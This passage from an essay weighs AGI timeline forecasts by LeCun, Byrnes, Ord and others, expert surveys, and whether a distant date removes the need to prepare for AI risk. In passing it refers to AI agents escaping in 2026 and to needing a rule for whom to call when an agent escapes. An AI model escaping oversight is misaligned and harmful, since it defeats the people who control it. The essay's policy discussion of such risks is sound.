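These people are predicting different things. A new paradigm isn't yet a working AGI, and LeCun has said elsewhere that human-level AI will take at least a decade and probably much more. He said it could take five to ten years if every plan succeeded, but thought that almost certainly wouldn't happen. Even so, none of the ranges in the table goes past 2050. LeCun's low opinion of language models hasn't pushed his dates far into the future either. He called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" in the same Brown University lecture where he gave the second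 of his forecasts.

One good reason to discount some of these dates is that several of the forecasters are trying to build the successor themselves. LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever run companies whose investors would probably not welcome a forecast as distant as 2070. LeCun, Chollet, Sutton and the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins have all criticised language models but have proposed four different replacements, and each has at times sounded hopeful that his own could work fairly soon. Unless AGI turns out to be a combination of their ideas, at least three of them are wrong about what it needs.

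That should lower anyone's confidence in each of the four, but it is weaker evidence about whether one of them will succeed. Suppose each puts a 60 per cent chance on his own method being the first to reach AGI, and doing so within ten years. Only one method can be first, so the true chances add up to at most 100 per cent and average at most 25 per cent. The four are therefore overconfident by an average of at least 35 percentage points. But if each method has a 10 per cent chance, there is a 40 per cent chance that one of them reaches AGI within the decade.

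### The case for less than one in a thousand

Some people who doubt language models are much more confident that AGI isn't near. In October 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 0.1 per cent. The contributor used a strict definition, under which an AGI must match people in how few examples it needs to learn, how reliably it works, how well it handles unfamiliar problems and how creative its ideas are.

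The contributor gave several reasons. Developers choose tests that language models have some chance of passing and that software can grade, so high scores may reflect memorisation more than intelligence. The models had brought little measurable benefit to ordinary businesses, and agents failed at most practical jobs. Data and money for further scaling were running out.

A follow-up essay compared how fast people and machines learn. By its figures, AlphaStar practised StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years, on top of what it learned from recorded human games. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practised for about 23 years. That far overstates how much any real player practises, and AlphaStar still needed more than 2,500 times as much.

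None of this rules out a different method, so the contributor also argued that a new paradigm, even if discovered soon, would be extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied with the example of a method that was known from a paper or two in 2018. Within seven years it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 further papers, and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes argued that a person told in 2018 to expect this would have called it extremely unlikely, so the contributor should be much less certain about how long a new method takes to develop.

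The contributor had a decent answer. If language models lead to AGI, then seven years wasn't long enough, since they hadn't got there by 2025. If they don't, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that AGI can be built in that time. Byrnes's example therefore can't establish that seven years is likely, but he was only objecting to near-certainty that AGI would take longer. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 0.1 per cent in seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years. The contributor wouldn't accept that figure, having written elsewhere that AGI might take significantly more or less than a century. To hold that view and still give 0.1 per cent for seven years, one has to believe that the chance is almost nil now and will rise a great deal later, which requires knowing quite a lot about the missing discovery.

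Later results have also weakened some of the reasons. In late 2025 the contributor asked why language models had never produced one correct new idea in any academic field. The proofs of 2026 contain some correct new ideas, and agents now finish long software jobs that they used to fail. The comparison of learning speeds has held up better, because those results don't show that the models learned from as few examples as a person would.

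### Estimates that assume a stall

Most published timelines combine scenarios where language models succeed with scenarios where they fail. Testing whether the limits of language models imply long timelines requires forecasts that assume the models fail, and these are rare.

One of Byrnes's readers made such a forecast, putting the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20 per cent if progress fizzles, depending on how. The reader's main reason was that a training run using about as much computation as a human lifetime of thinking had become cheap and might cost about $30,000 by 2030, which would let many more people experiment at that scale.

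Another reader thought a stall would be "a big sigh of relief". On this view, the success of language models is the only reason anyone has very short timelines, and neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's learning algorithm without finding it. This reader suspected that people who would still expect AGI in a decade even if language models stalled were repeating a belief they formed while the models were doing well. By the end, the two weren't sure that they disagreed.

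The first reader's 20 per cent is more favourable to sceptics than it looks. If the chance stays at 20 per cent in every decade, it reaches 36 per cent after 20 years and 49 per cent after 30, and the median wait is 31 years. So someone who takes the risk seriously can still think AGI is more likely than not to be decades away if language models stall. Alexander gives a one-in-four chance within three to five years, whereas at the reader's rate it would take about 13 years to reach one in four. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, and the difference between them shows how little anyone knows about this case.

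### What two surveys asked

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that experts expect a long wait. Of its 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) cited academic opinion of this kind in support of LeCun. A commenter on Toner's essay wrote that the AAAI result "implies longer timelines".

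That comment makes the long-timelines inference, but the question the reader cited has no date in it. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected somebody to find a successor next year or in 2150.

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116.

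Those two answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, and the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. Respondents may have imagined abstract tasks when asked about tasks, and actual surgeons and teachers when asked about jobs. Quoting only 2116 to support scepticism, or only 2047 to support alarm, leaves out half of the result.

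It is tempting to put the two surveys together. Suppose the typical expert gives language models a 20 per cent chance of being enough, and an even chance of AGI by 2047. Suppose also that if language models are enough, AGI is certain to arrive by then, which leaves as little as possible for a successor to explain. Then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × F_S = 0.5

and F_S, the chance of AGI by 2047 if a successor is necessary, comes to 37.5 per cent. That would be bad news for anyone who thinks the AAAI result implies a long wait.

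But the calculation isn't legitimate, because the 76 per cent is a share of people, not a probability, and can't be converted into a typical respondent's estimate. AI Impacts surveyed authors at particular conferences and journals, while AAAI heard from a different and much smaller group, so the doubters in one survey may not have been the people giving dates in the other. AAAI's phrase "current approaches" could also mean anything from bigger text predictors to deep learning as a whole. Comparing the two results shows little more than that they are compatible.

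The survey answers are also old. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task moved 13 years closer, so the 2023 answers may be a poor guide to what the same researchers think after the proofs of 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay from 2026, argues that cautious people should give forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) less weight than trends in benchmark scores and revenue. The essay accepts that new technical obstacles or political intervention could still delay AI, and disputes only that a long wait is the conservative assumption. A commenter replied that rising revenue could equally come from a bubble, or from narrow products that never lead to AGI.

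### Whether a distant date means there is no need to prepare

Even if the sceptics are right and AGI is 25 years away, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that this "still obviously warrants urgent planning right now". People plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. He estimates that, even on that timeline, he would be more likely to die from AGI than from everything else combined. That claim depends on his very high estimate of the danger, which the comparison with retirement doesn't require.

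Whether there is time to wait depends on how long the preparations take. Toner's examples from the old debate were safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies. Some of these take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, the agency opened in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it took more than three years to become law. Research fields also take years to grow. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

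The next table gives the chance that a 15-year programme of research and institution-building would finish before AGI arrives. The first row uses the reader's figure of 20 per cent a decade. The second row treats every date in a range like Byrnes's as equally likely, which simplifies his view. The third row is for a sceptic who is certain of a long wait.

| When AGI arrives | Start now | Start in 5 years | Start in 10 years |
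|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance in each decade | 72% | 64% | 57% |
| At any time from 5 to 25 years from now | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| At any time from 30 to 60 years from now | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the sceptic in the third row can delay preparing for ten years without lowering the chance of being ready. That sceptic has to be sure that AGI won't arrive in the next 30 years, which is a much stronger belief than thinking it probably won't. In the first row, the median wait is also about 30 years, but each five years of delay still lowers the chance of being ready by seven or eight percentage points. So whether "decades away" means "no need to prepare" depends mostly on how likely AGI is to arrive early.

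Uncertainty isn't a good reason to wait either. Ord compares waiting to the behaviour of a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also think it may not erupt. Ord doesn't expect the uncertainty about AI to go away until events are under way, when only crude and hurried measures will be left.

LeCun, the best-known sceptic, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but his argument doesn't rely on dangerous AI being far away. He thinks company leaders do harm by frightening the public, and that competent people can prevent trouble like the escapes of 2026. Even if he is right, someone still has to prevent it, so the case for better oversight and design remains.

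Many researchers with long timelines are less relaxed than he is. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### How much to spend on the near term

Preparing for a distant date involves different work from preparing for a near one. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He argues that nobody should plan for a single date within such a range, and that humanity should hedge against an early arrival while also doing things that take years to produce results, such as founding organisations, training students and doing basic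 research.

Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so even if the book is worthless when AI arrives first, it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he exaggerated the problem. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

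He also warns against basing plans on present conditions. By 2035 the leading companies may be different, possibly because a bubble has burst. China may have built its own strong chip industry. Unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI policy. Anyone planning for that world should put less effort into proposals that fit today's politicians and companies, and should avoid predictions that will look foolish if nothing dramatic happens for years.

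A critic of this essay replied that most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway, because their work can make more difference there. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to design measures for a world that looks like today's. The critic also thinks that an early arrival would be more dangerous. People may also think more clearly about concrete, near events than remote ones.

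A simple calculation shows when the critic is right. Let q be the chance of an early arrival, and suppose that an hour spent on that case does k times as much good, if AI does come early, as an hour spent on the late case does if AI comes late. If each hour helps in only one of the two cases, the early case deserves the next hour when q × k is greater than 1 − q, or

k > (1 − q)/q

With Ord's one in five chance of early arrival, effort on the early case must be more than four times as effective as effort on the late case to be the better choice. That is plausible for a neglected problem. With a 5 per cent chance, it must be more than 19 times as effective, which is much harder to believe.

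Doubts about language models ought to change how people divide money and careers between emergency measures and slow work. Someone who becomes convinced that scaling will fail should lower q and move some of both towards slow work, such as founding a university department instead of rushing out a policy brief. The doubts don't justify giving up both kinds of work. The two kinds also overlap, since better security at AI companies helps whether timelines are short or long.

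### Waiting for the successor to take shape

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue for waiting, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. Much safety work from before language models assumed that designers would have to write an AI's goals by hand, which nobody does with a chatbot. Research on today's models could prove just as irrelevant to a successor. Later researchers will know more and have better tools. Early rules might also put the wrong definitions into law.

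This is a serious argument, and it is probably right for some kinds of work, but early research sometimes carries over to later systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short video clips and asking which clip in each pair was better. They were studying how to give an AI a goal that is hard to write down, and they experimented with simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. The method also made chatbots much easier to sell, so it may have sped up the arrival of the systems it was meant to make safer.

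If a field needs ten years to develop good safety methods, waiting works only if the successor to language models is recognisable at least ten years before it becomes dangerous. Byrnes, who expects at most two years of warning, wants the work finished while the new method still looks irrelevant. Greenblatt expects more gradual progress, but even that would have to be very slow to provide ten years of warning.

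Byrnes also doubts that the successor itself could help with safety research in time. He thinks that by the time it can, turning it into a superintelligence will take only a little more tinkering, while making it safe will still require difficult new ideas. The results of 2026 give some reason to think that language models will help more than he expects. If they do, postponing part of the research looks better than he allows.

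If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train the successor to language models on cheap hardware, a government that prepared by monitoring every giant data centre would gain only a little safety. Campaigns against language models might even help the people trying to build that successor. Byrnes complains that these researchers already describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness", and can present themselves as allies of anyone who dislikes today's chatbots.

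So the kind of preparation matters as well as the timing. A detailed technical standard for language models may be useless in 20 years. Secure computers, outside inspectors and a clear rule about whom to call when an agent escapes would be useful with almost any kind of AI. Byrnes studies the brain because he expects the successor to language models to resemble it, and brains can be studied now. If LeCun's method succeeds first, some of that research will have been wasted, a loss of a few people's working years.
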